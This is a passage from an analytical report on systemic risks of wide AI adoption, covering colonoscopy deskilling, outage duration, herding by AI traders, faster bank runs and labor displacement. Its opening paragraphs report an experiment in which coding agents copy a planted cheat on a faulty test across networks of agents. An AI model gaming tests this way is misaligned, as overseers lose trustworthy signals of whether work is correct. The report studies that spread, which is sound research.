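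To see whether cheating would spread further, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest planted agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

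The 44% figure counts exposed agents, some of whom had several cheating neighbors. The chance of catching the habit from any one neighbor, p, was therefore presumably lower, and m was presumably below 2.6, the result of multiplying 44% by six neighbors. The planted cheater also can't explain most of the early cheating. It had only six neighbors, about 3% of the 191 agents who were free to choose, but 11% cheated in the first round. Many of them must have come up with a cheat themselves. Vaid found in a separate experiment that seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. Agents in the same part of a network might therefore cheat together partly because they had seen the same failures, rather than because they had copied one another. The experiments that changed only the contents of the shared file are better evidence of copying.

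The spread also had limits. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they moved to a second problem in the same conversation with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared (39% against 32%). In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

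Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Some models may therefore almost never copy cheats, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied them far more often than a GPT model did. All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show that a rule violation can spread between agents without any change to their models, but not how often this happens in real companies or whether more harmful behavior would spread as easily.

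### Whether people can still take over

Either mechanism does less damage if people can do the work while the AI is down or untrustworthy. In the earlier example of spare staff, employers lost this ability by cutting jobs. They could also lose it even if they keep all their staff, because people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it.

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers and compared the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that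 the confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and that seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the decline. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters.

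| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either group. AI may even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those taught conventionally, though the study included only six doctors.

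In the two main studies, the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore disappear once people stop using AI. That would be reassuring about a permanent withdrawal but less so about an outage, when people who are used to AI lose it without notice. The Norwegian result is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, and they may never have relied on it much. Also, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

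Neither study provides much evidence about the more serious possibility that a profession stops training people to work without AI. All of these doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they had a skill to fall back on. The evidence so far supports modest concern about individual doctors, but the long-term effect on whole professions is unknown.

### Whether outages would stay short

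Engineers have generally fixed outages quickly, which is the obvious objection to treating them as a catastrophic risk. Even the Microsoft outage ended within about a day, and many people could catch up on their work afterward. If AI did 80% of a country's work and all of it stopped for a day with nobody to take over, the country would lose about 0.2% of a year's output, less than an extra public holiday would cost. A three-month outage would cost 20%, so the risk depends largely on whether anything could keep AI down that long.

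Physical damage to data centers could cause a long outage. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit several Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and further damage from the water used to fight fires, and drone activity disrupted its sites in the region again weeks later. Customers could move their work to Amazon data centers elsewhere because enough capacity was left. Replacing much of the world's AI capacity at once would be far harder. The Memphis data center alone cost an estimated $12.9 billion, according to Epoch AI, and a company can't restore destroyed chips from a backup.

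Repairs can also depend on the system that has failed. During the Microsoft outage, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats in Teams, one of the products that the outage disrupted. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help diagnose such failures more quickly. The agents will probably shorten most outages, but an outage that also stops the agents could last longer, especially if few engineers still know how to diagnose failures themselves. A power company that needed AI to restart its grid would be in a worse position, because the data centers that run the AI need power from the grid.

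A quick recovery also requires a working version to go back to. Microsoft ended the October 2025 outage by returning its servers to their last known good configuration. Contagion can make this impossible, because the faults are in records, code and messages that agents have written, possibly over months. Restarted agents could pick up the faults again from the old files, so people would have to work out which files to trust.

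Even a brief outage can cause irreversible harm. A patient who needs an urgent diagnosis can't wait a day for it. Microsoft's new target is to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour, but Claims Journal reports that one recent urgent fix took five or six days to reach all of the company's servers. Hospitals can manage for that long if they have enough staff and a procedure that works without AI. If they don't, many people could die before the fault is fixed. This would be a catastrophe only if it happened across most of a country's hospitals or other vital services at once.

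None of the outages of 2025 and 2026 came close to combining these conditions. But wider use could create them even if models don't improve, as firms move more urgent work to AI and a run of minor failures makes manual procedures look unnecessary. A Microsoft executive told the company's internal review that the component behind the November outage had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures".

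## Herding by AI systems in financial markets and banks

Financial markets can crash without an outage or a faulty model. If many traders sell at once, each for a sensible reason, prices may fall so far that others have to sell too. AI could make this kind of herding more common even if it makes traders less likely to copy one another, because systems that don't use each other's trades as input can still reach the same decision from the same news.

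### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people ignore their own information because other people's actions seem more informative. Suppose a share costs $50 and is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. Investors decide in turn whether to buy. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier investors did but not their tips.

1. Ann has only her own tip. It is good, so she buys.
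2. Ben infers that Ann's tip was good. His own tip is also good, so he buys too. If it had been bad, the two tips would have canceled out, and he would have followed his own.
3. Carla infers that both earlier tips were good. Even if hers is bad, the evidence favors buying by two to one, so she buys.
4. Dan learns nothing from Carla's purchase, because she would have bought in any case. He is in the same position as she was and also buys, as does everyone after him.

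The investors have about a 16% chance of settling on the wrong choice. An investor relying only on her own tip would be wrong 30% of the time, so it makes sense for each of them to follow the others. But a hundred investors who pooled their tips would almost never be wrong, and the cascade wastes nearly all the information in those tips. Because the cascade rests on only two tips, a little public news can reverse it.

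In most markets, the price would rise as Ann and Ben bought. If it fully reflected their two good tips, the share would cost about $84 by Carla's turn. If Carla got a bad tip, she would value it at $70 and sell, so she would be following her own information. A cascade can therefore happen only if something keeps the price from adjusting fully, such as doubt about whether the earlier buyers knew anything.

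Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested language models in a market of this kind by copying an experiment that other economists had run with financial professionals. An asset is normally worth 50, but there is a 15% chance of an event that makes it worth either 0 or 100. If the event happens, nearly all the traders get tips that are 70% accurate. The market maker, who sets the price, gets no tips and doesn't know whether the event has happened, so the price responds slowly to trades.

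In the main version, the models bought on good tips and sold on bad ones 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The professionals made the same trade regardless of their tip 12% of the time, and the models never did. Across all the study's comparisons, the models followed their tips 61% to 97% of the time, and the professionals 46% to 51%. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by people following the crowd.

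However, the models mostly avoided herding because they ignored useful evidence from earlier trades. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. A trader who took account of those trades would have valued the asset at 96 with a good tip and 83 with a bad one, and bought either way. Claude 3.7 considered only the tip, valued the asset at 70 with a good one and 30 with a bad one, and chose to sell if the tip was bad. When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make the most profitable decisions, the models followed their tips only 19% of the time and joined the crowd 47% of the time. Investment firms will presumably want their systems to make money, so the 97% figure probably overstates how independently AI would trade.

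The colors used to show tips also affected the models' decisions. With green for good tips and red for bad ones, the models followed their tips 99% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colors, the rate fell to 51%, and in a quarter of cases the models did the opposite of what both tips recommended. Funds that used the same model would share this weakness.

### Similar trades without imitation

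Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate tip, but real trading systems mostly use the same prices, company reports and news. If a thousand funds use the same model and it misclassifies an earnings report as bad news, all of them may sell within seconds, even if none copies another.

The main precedent is portfolio insurance, which American pension funds and other investors used widely in the 1980s. It was a rule for selling stocks as prices fell, so that a fund's value would stay above a chosen minimum. In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $80 million and keeps three times the difference, or $60 million, in stocks. If stocks fall by 10%, its stocks are worth $54 million and the whole fund is worth $94 million. The difference is now $14 million, so the fund sells $12 million of stocks to bring its holding down to $42 million.

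This works well for one fund, because its sales are too small to affect the market. But if many funds follow the rule, their sales push prices down, and the lower prices require them to sell again. If each 1% fall in prices leads to sales that cause a further fall of f%, the total fall is the original one multiplied by

1 + f + f² + ... = 1/(1 − f)

The table uses invented numbers to show what happens after bad news that would lower prices by 5% on its own.

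| Funds with portfolio insurance | f | Total fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 6.3% |
| 200 | 0.4 | 8.3% |
| 400 | 0.8 | 25% |

With the rule unchanged, going from 100 funds to 200 adds two percentage points to the fall, while going from 200 to 400 adds almost 17. At 500 funds, f reaches 1, and prices keep falling until new buyers appear or trading stops.

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of American stocks fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. A presidential task force estimated that portfolio insurance, which used formulas to decide how much to sell as prices fell, covered $60 billion to $90 billion of stocks, only a few percent of the market. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion after prices fell the week before, but they had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening. On Monday the 19th, they sold about $4 billion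 in stock index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index later at an agreed price.

Hayne Leland, one of the inventors of portfolio insurance, later argued with Gerard Gennotte that such modest sales could cause a crash if other investors mistook them for selling by people who had bad news. An automatic rule could then set off something like a cascade among people who weren't using it. But portfolio insurance can't be the whole explanation. The economist Richard Roll pointed out that stock markets around the world fell that month, several by more than the American one, and most had little or no portfolio insurance.

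In August 2007, a group of hedge funds that chose stocks by computer lost heavily over three days, although the market as a whole had no comparable losses. The funds held similar portfolios, largely because they applied similar methods to the same data. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo inferred that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly. This lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds, which then sold too. Prices soon rebounded, but funds that had already sold missed much of the recovery.

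The flash crash of May 6, 2010 was faster still. An investment firm's program was selling $4.1 billion of futures at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders began passing the contracts back and forth, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. American stock prices fell by more than 5% in minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

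### AI traders with a shared false belief

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiment on herding through shared signals. They separate each trade into a part that corrects the price and a part that doesn't. If a share worth $120 is trading at $100, a trader who buys because of the $20 gap helps correct the price. The other part of the trade may reflect recent price movements, analysts' opinions or the trader's existing holdings.

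Seven language models responded to 64 market scenarios in which these conditions varied. The researchers averaged five responses per scenario, removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap could explain, and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Two factors, a pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company, together explained 48% of the variation between pairs on one measure and 58% on another, though coming from the same company made no significant difference.

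The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021. By the variance formula for correlated errors, averaging more models can't reduce the variance below 0.010, about half that figure. Averaging even a very large group of these models therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The remainder also includes reasonable behavior. If an analyst's opinion is informative, two good models should both respond to it, and their trades will correlate as a result.

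Ross and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after about a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after about two thirds. AI traders replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. For each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders rose. With only AI traders, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously.

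In the last experiment, every AI trader received the same eight pieces of false commentary in every round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. More AI participation now made the market worse. When all the traders were AI systems, the average error was five to seven times as large as in the market of random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, Haiku's 54% and Gemini's 68%. With neutral commentary, the figure was 100% for all three.

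The same models improved the market when their shared information was accurate and destabilized it when that information was false, and both effects grew with the share of AI traders. This is good evidence that the danger can increase with adoption alone, at least in a simulation. It is much weaker evidence for the title's claim about better models, because each simulated market contained only one kind of model. The correlation between different models, which rose with capability, therefore did not affect the results.

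The size of the error also depends on strong assumptions. The commentary told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they follow instructions. The experiment included no hedge funds that could buy the asset when it became too cheap. The AI agents replaced random traders, which are an easy benchmark, and the result might have been different if they had replaced skilled people. The researchers ran each condition only three or five times, used small and mid-level models, and didn't model the many connected assets of a real market.

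Hansen and Lee found that models seldom copy the crowd unless prompted to seek the largest profit. This is compatible with Ross and colleagues' finding that models trade alike when they share information. Another simulation study, *Machine Spirits* (2026), concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with language-model traders will develop a bubble.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the Federal Reserve system, combines both mechanisms in a mathematical model. When many agents rely on one underlying model, adding more agents can't reduce the expected loss in the worst cases below a fixed minimum. Deference among agents adds a multiplier. In a simple version, each agent sells some amount for its own reasons, plus a fraction d of what the others sell on average. Total sales are then 1/(1 − d) times what they would be without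 deference, the same formula as for portfolio insurance. The multiplier is 2 if d is 0.5, and 10 if d rises to 0.9 in a panic.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove this risk, and that the only way to remove it is to limit dependence on a shared model beforehand. For irreversible harm, this conclusion follows largely from their assumption that nobody can intercept the harmful action in time. But many financial losses are reversible. For example, exchanges canceled thousands of trades after the flash crash. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting their mathematical model to real data as an open problem.

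### Bank runs and shared suppliers

A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and lends out or invests most of the rest. If too many customers want their money at once, it may have to sell investments at a loss, which gives the remaining customers a reason to leave too. Whether the bank survives can depend on how fast customers withdraw. Suppose a bank has cash for 15% of its deposits and can raise another 5% each day. It can pay out 30% of deposits over ten days, but if customers withdraw that much in an hour, it will run out of cash.

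Bank runs have already become much faster. Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion of deposits over about ten days in September 2008. On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the next morning they had asked to withdraw another $100 billion. These customers had read messages from other people and used ordinary online banking.

AI agents could remove the remaining delay by moving money automatically when they notice signs of trouble, or just a better interest rate elsewhere. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech on November 16, 2026 that even legitimate agents acting for retail customers could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards (Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026)). Barr said major banks had already found agents trying to act in customers'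 accounts without verifiable authorization, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

This risk has a threshold. The bank in the example has enough cash to pay if agents withdraw 10% of its deposits in the same minute, but not if they withdraw 30%. Government deposit insurance would help by giving customers less reason to flee, but an agent might still move insured money to get a higher interest rate. Money withdrawn from one bank usually ends up at another, so the whole system is in danger only if agents withdraw from many banks at once, perhaps because they all act on the same false report.

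Barr had a similar concern about trading. He said that traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to new information in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could disrupt markets more broadly. But he also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. His warning is therefore mostly about what could happen if adoption increases. In a speech published a year earlier by the Federal Reserve (2025), another governor, Lisa Cook, said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

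In the Fed's latest survey of market contacts, 87% named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Reuters reports that their worries included cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in stock prices if AI profits disappoint, so the figure is a poor measure of how many fear herding.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has put more emphasis on suppliers. Its article *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) examines how banks and asset managers use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that institutions can face shared risks even if they use AI for different tasks. For example, if two banks rent the same model, an outage might stop fraud checks at one and loan decisions at the other. A bank may also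 be exposed through borrowers that depend on the same supplier. The ECB article calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

An earlier ECB article, quoted in Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*, addressed trading more explicitly. It warned that supply and demand for financial assets could be systematically distorted if many institutions used AI to choose investments and relied on only a few providers. Both conditions concern how people use AI rather than how capable it is. None of these central-bank assessments estimates how likely AI is to cause a crash, which would be hard to estimate while language models rarely trade autonomously.

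### When a crash becomes a catastrophe

A fall in stock prices doesn't destroy factories or skills, and a buyer gains whatever a panicked seller loses by selling too cheaply. The American economy kept growing after the crash of 1987, and the Dow regained its earlier peak within about two years. Even a much larger crash caused by AI could be over in a day if the underlying companies were sound.

A crash does far more damage when it spreads to borrowers and banks. Investors who have borrowed to buy assets must sell when prices fall, and their lenders take losses if the sales don't raise enough. Banks with large losses lend less, so healthy companies can't pay suppliers or wages. Between 1929 and 1933, thousands of American banks failed and the country's output fell by more than a quarter. The irreversible harm from a financial catastrophe may be political rather than economic. American output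 recovered within several years, but the Depression also helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany.

Central banks can often interrupt this process. They can create money and lend it to a bank that has good assets but can't sell them quickly. The morning after the 1987 crash, the Federal Reserve said it was ready to supply cash to the financial system. In March 2023, the US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, and the Fed offered other banks loans against their bonds. Banks also have more protection of their own than they had in 1929. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes European banks as in a strong position to absorb shocks, but warns that losses at other financial firms could spread to them.

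Rescues make a lasting catastrophe from herding alone fairly unlikely, because they give people time to discover that a shared belief was false, after which the price can recover. They work less well if the assets are worth less than everyone thought, as they would be if banks' AI systems had approved bad loans for years. New money can keep such banks open, but somebody still has to bear the losses.

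A rescue also has to arrive in time. Silicon Valley Bank tried to borrow from the Fed as customers left, but couldn't move enough collateral there before it failed. Officials then had a weekend to arrange the guarantee. If AI agents emptied dozens of banks within an hour on a weekday, officials would have to decide almost immediately which banks were sound, possibly with the help of AI systems that had misread the same news. A catastrophe would be even more likely if payments also stopped, because even people with money in the bank couldn't buy food or fuel.

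Central banks may also find it harder to influence AI traders than human ones. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. He recommends that central banks adopt simpler rules and rely less on deliberate ambiguity, and that markets have separate parts where humans could take over. The claim that people can't understand the agents' reasoning even in principle is speculative, but a human fallback would be valuable even if the claim is wrong.

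The prospect of rescue may encourage herding. The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed that a government can let one bank fail but may have to save many that fail together, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks. A bank that uses the same AI model as its rivals can expect to need help only when they do, while a bank that buys an unusual model and gets into trouble alone might have to close.

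## Job losses faster than workers can adjust

Labor markets absorb many job losses in ordinary times. About 164 million Americans have jobs, so if 1.5% of them become unemployed in a month, about 2.5 million people start looking for work. Unemployment stays low as long as a similar number of people find jobs. AI would become dangerous if it removed jobs faster than workers could move to new ones. This danger depends on how fast adoption rises as well as on its level, whereas the danger from correlated failure depends mainly on the level.

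### Why the pace matters

Let s be the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs each month and become unemployed, and f the share of unemployed people who find work. With E people employed and U unemployed, unemployment is steady when sE = fU. The unemployment rate is then

U/(E + U) = s/(s + f)

Mankiw and Scarth derive this formula in their economics textbook for a labor force of fixed size. If s is 1.5% and f is 28%, the unemployment rate is 5.1%. If AI eliminates 20% of jobs over 20 years, and employers create as many new ones elsewhere, s rises by about 0.08 percentage points. If the same change takes four years, s rises by about 0.42 points.

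| Scenario | s | f | Steady unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement by AI | 1.50% | 28% | 5.1% |
| 20% of jobs over 20 years | 1.58% | 28% | 5.4% |
| 20% of jobs over four years | 1.92% | 28% | 6.4% |
| 20% of jobs over four years, with work harder to find | 1.92% | 20% | 8.7% |

As long as the monthly job-finding rate, f, stays at 28%, fast and slow displacement cause almost the same total unemployment. An extra 0.27 points of unemployment for 20 years and an extra 1.3 points for four years both add up to about 5.3 point-years, because a displaced worker takes an average of 3.6 months to find a job either way. But if f falls to 20%, the total nearly triples, partly because people who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons also search longer.

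Rapid displacement could itself lower f, since more people would compete for each vacancy. In a common simple model of hiring, f is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of unemployed people per vacancy, so doubling that number would lower f from 28% to about 20%.

Losing a job also does more lasting damage when unemployment is high. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs eventually lost 1.4 years' worth of their earlier earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%.

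The formula assumes that new jobs appear as quickly as old ones disappear, that a displaced translator finds work as easily as anyone else, and that nobody stops searching. The Richmond Fed describes a fuller framework, which also counts people who enter unemployment from outside the labor force, such as new graduates, and people who stop searching. People who stop searching no longer count as unemployed, so the official unemployment rate can fall while workers' prospects get worse.

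None of the rates in the table would be catastrophic. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, and the country recovered. For unemployment to reach about 23%, close to the worst of the Great Depression, AI would have to eliminate half of all jobs in five years while f fell to 8%, at which the average job search would last more than a year.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also treats the speed of change as decisive. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) describes a gradual scenario in which many workers retrain or find new jobs and real wages rise. It also describes a "jobless boom" in which capabilities and adoption both grow extremely fast, layoffs soar, and a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable.

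### Displacement, new tasks and wages

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When a machine takes over a task, demand for workers falls, which they call the displacement effect. Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, and this reinstatement effect raises demand for workers. A productivity effect helps workers too, since lower costs let firms sell more and hire for the tasks that remain. For example, an accounting firm might use AI to sort invoices, win more clients by charging less, and move some staff to investigating suspicious payments.

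In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement (automation taking over workers' tasks) reduced American labor demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers) raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. So new tasks have offset automation in the past, but they are not guaranteed to keep pace with it.

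Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but barely reduce costs, so they displace people without raising productivity much. A mediocre customer-service bot that firms everywhere adopted could be worse for workers than an excellent one, which would at least make the country much richer.

New tasks can also arrive too late for the people who need them. Starting in the 1920s, American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switching, one city at a time. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that later generations of young women were no less likely to work, because secretarial, restaurant and other jobs had grown. But women who were already operators when their city switched were less likely to be working a decade later, and those still working had often moved to lower-paid jobs.

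In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages change as AI continues to automate more complex tasks. If enough tasks always remain too complex for AI, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages first rise and then collapse. AI reaches that limit within 20 years in one scenario and within five in another.

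A simplified version of their model shows why. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machine capacity and L the amount of labor. If tasks complement one another, so that a shortage in one holds back the rest, output could be

Y = 1/(a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labor. The table sets L at 1 and K at 10.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
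|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

(In the last row, people and machines are interchangeable, so output is simply K + L.)

At first, machines make human work more valuable, because the tasks that only people can do limit total output. Later, workers compete for the few tasks that remain, and the wage falls to what a machine would cost. More machines would postpone that fall. With K at 100, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment.

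High wages halfway through automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will stay high. But the final collapse in wages requires AI that can do nearly everything people can, so it depends on frontier capability much more than a temporary surge in unemployment does.

### The evidence to the end of 2026

The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), tracks young workers using records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to language models. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it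 had grown as fast as in the others.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% across the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread displacement. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Base pay has barely changed.

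The gap has grown, though less than the headlines suggest. It was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026 by the study's current, simpler measure. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. About 8% of workers said that chatbots had created new tasks for them, including some who did not use the tools themselves. Low adoption can't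 fully explain the result, because an earlier Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard found that half of workers in these occupations had used ChatGPT.

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale explained in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk. They compared changes in the mix of occupations across the American labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with changes in earlier periods. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was in wide use. Exposure to AI had no visible relationship with changes in employment or unemployment. A later update also found only a modest effect and no spike in automation-related job losses, according to Traders Union's *U.S.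 labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. Overall unemployment fell because the labor force shrank by about a million, while the number of people with jobs fell by about 120,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes one economist who calls the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one. Rainey also notes that economists consider people leaving the workforce the wrong reason for unemployment to fall.

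The smaller labor force does not show hidden displacement by AI. The share of adults who have or want work has barely changed since January, and the number of people outside the labor force who want a job fell by more than half a million in November. Retirement could explain much of the labor force's decline.

The rate at which people find work is more worrying. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) reports that it has fallen for three years, especially for unemployed people who are of prime working age or college-educated. This is unusual for a growing economy. The Chicago Fed calls the current market "low-hire, low-fire". Such a market can have the same unemployment rate as one with more hiring and firing and still be more fragile. If f is 20% and s is 1.07%, unemployment is 5.1%, as in the original example. If AI then displaced 20% of jobs over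 four years, unemployment would rise to 6.9% instead of 6.4%, even if finding work got no harder.

In a speech on economic conditions and monetary policy in Detroit on September 29, 2026, Barr said that AI had not yet materially affected the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare (Campbell, 2026, *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*). In November he again saw "relatively little displacement" but also signs that AI was replacing younger workers in some sectors (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Barr: US should prepare for 'serious' AI job disruption*). His assessment fits the national data well.

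### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because a measure of the entire occupational mix, like Yale's, could easily miss a shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among that 57% is about 1% of all employment at most.

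The Danish study compares workers who use AI with similar workers who don't, so it could miss an effect on both groups. It could also miss a drop in hiring, because people a firm never hired don't appear among its employees. The ADP study instead compares occupations, which could lead it to attribute changes to AI that have other causes, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways unrelated to AI.

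Education is the most serious of these. In the main version of the ADP analysis, young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces this gap to 9 points. In another version, the adjusted gap is only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The data don't show whether the adjusted figures are better estimates. They are if young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

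The pandemic also distorted the baseline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since lost about 30. Some of that fall reversed the earlier gain. But the gain had disappeared by November 2022, and the most exposed occupations kept losing ground for more than three years afterward, which a return to normal wouldn't explain. Higher interest rates don't explain it well either, since adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them makes almost no difference.

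ADP's customers may not represent the country, because the sample contains few small firms and too many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points among young workers in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, where it was not statistically significant. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) mentions two other American studies. Johnston and Makridis found that exposure to AI was associated with rising employment in a sector, while Tucker found less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries, though some of that trend may have begun before ChatGPT.

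AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the reduction is uncertain and may be well below 19%. None of the evidence shows displacement close to 5% of jobs a year, the pace in the four-year example. The Danish study and several of the American ones end before the large improvement in AI agents in 2026, so they provide little evidence about how agents will affect employment once most firms use them.

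### Falling demand and a shrinking tax base

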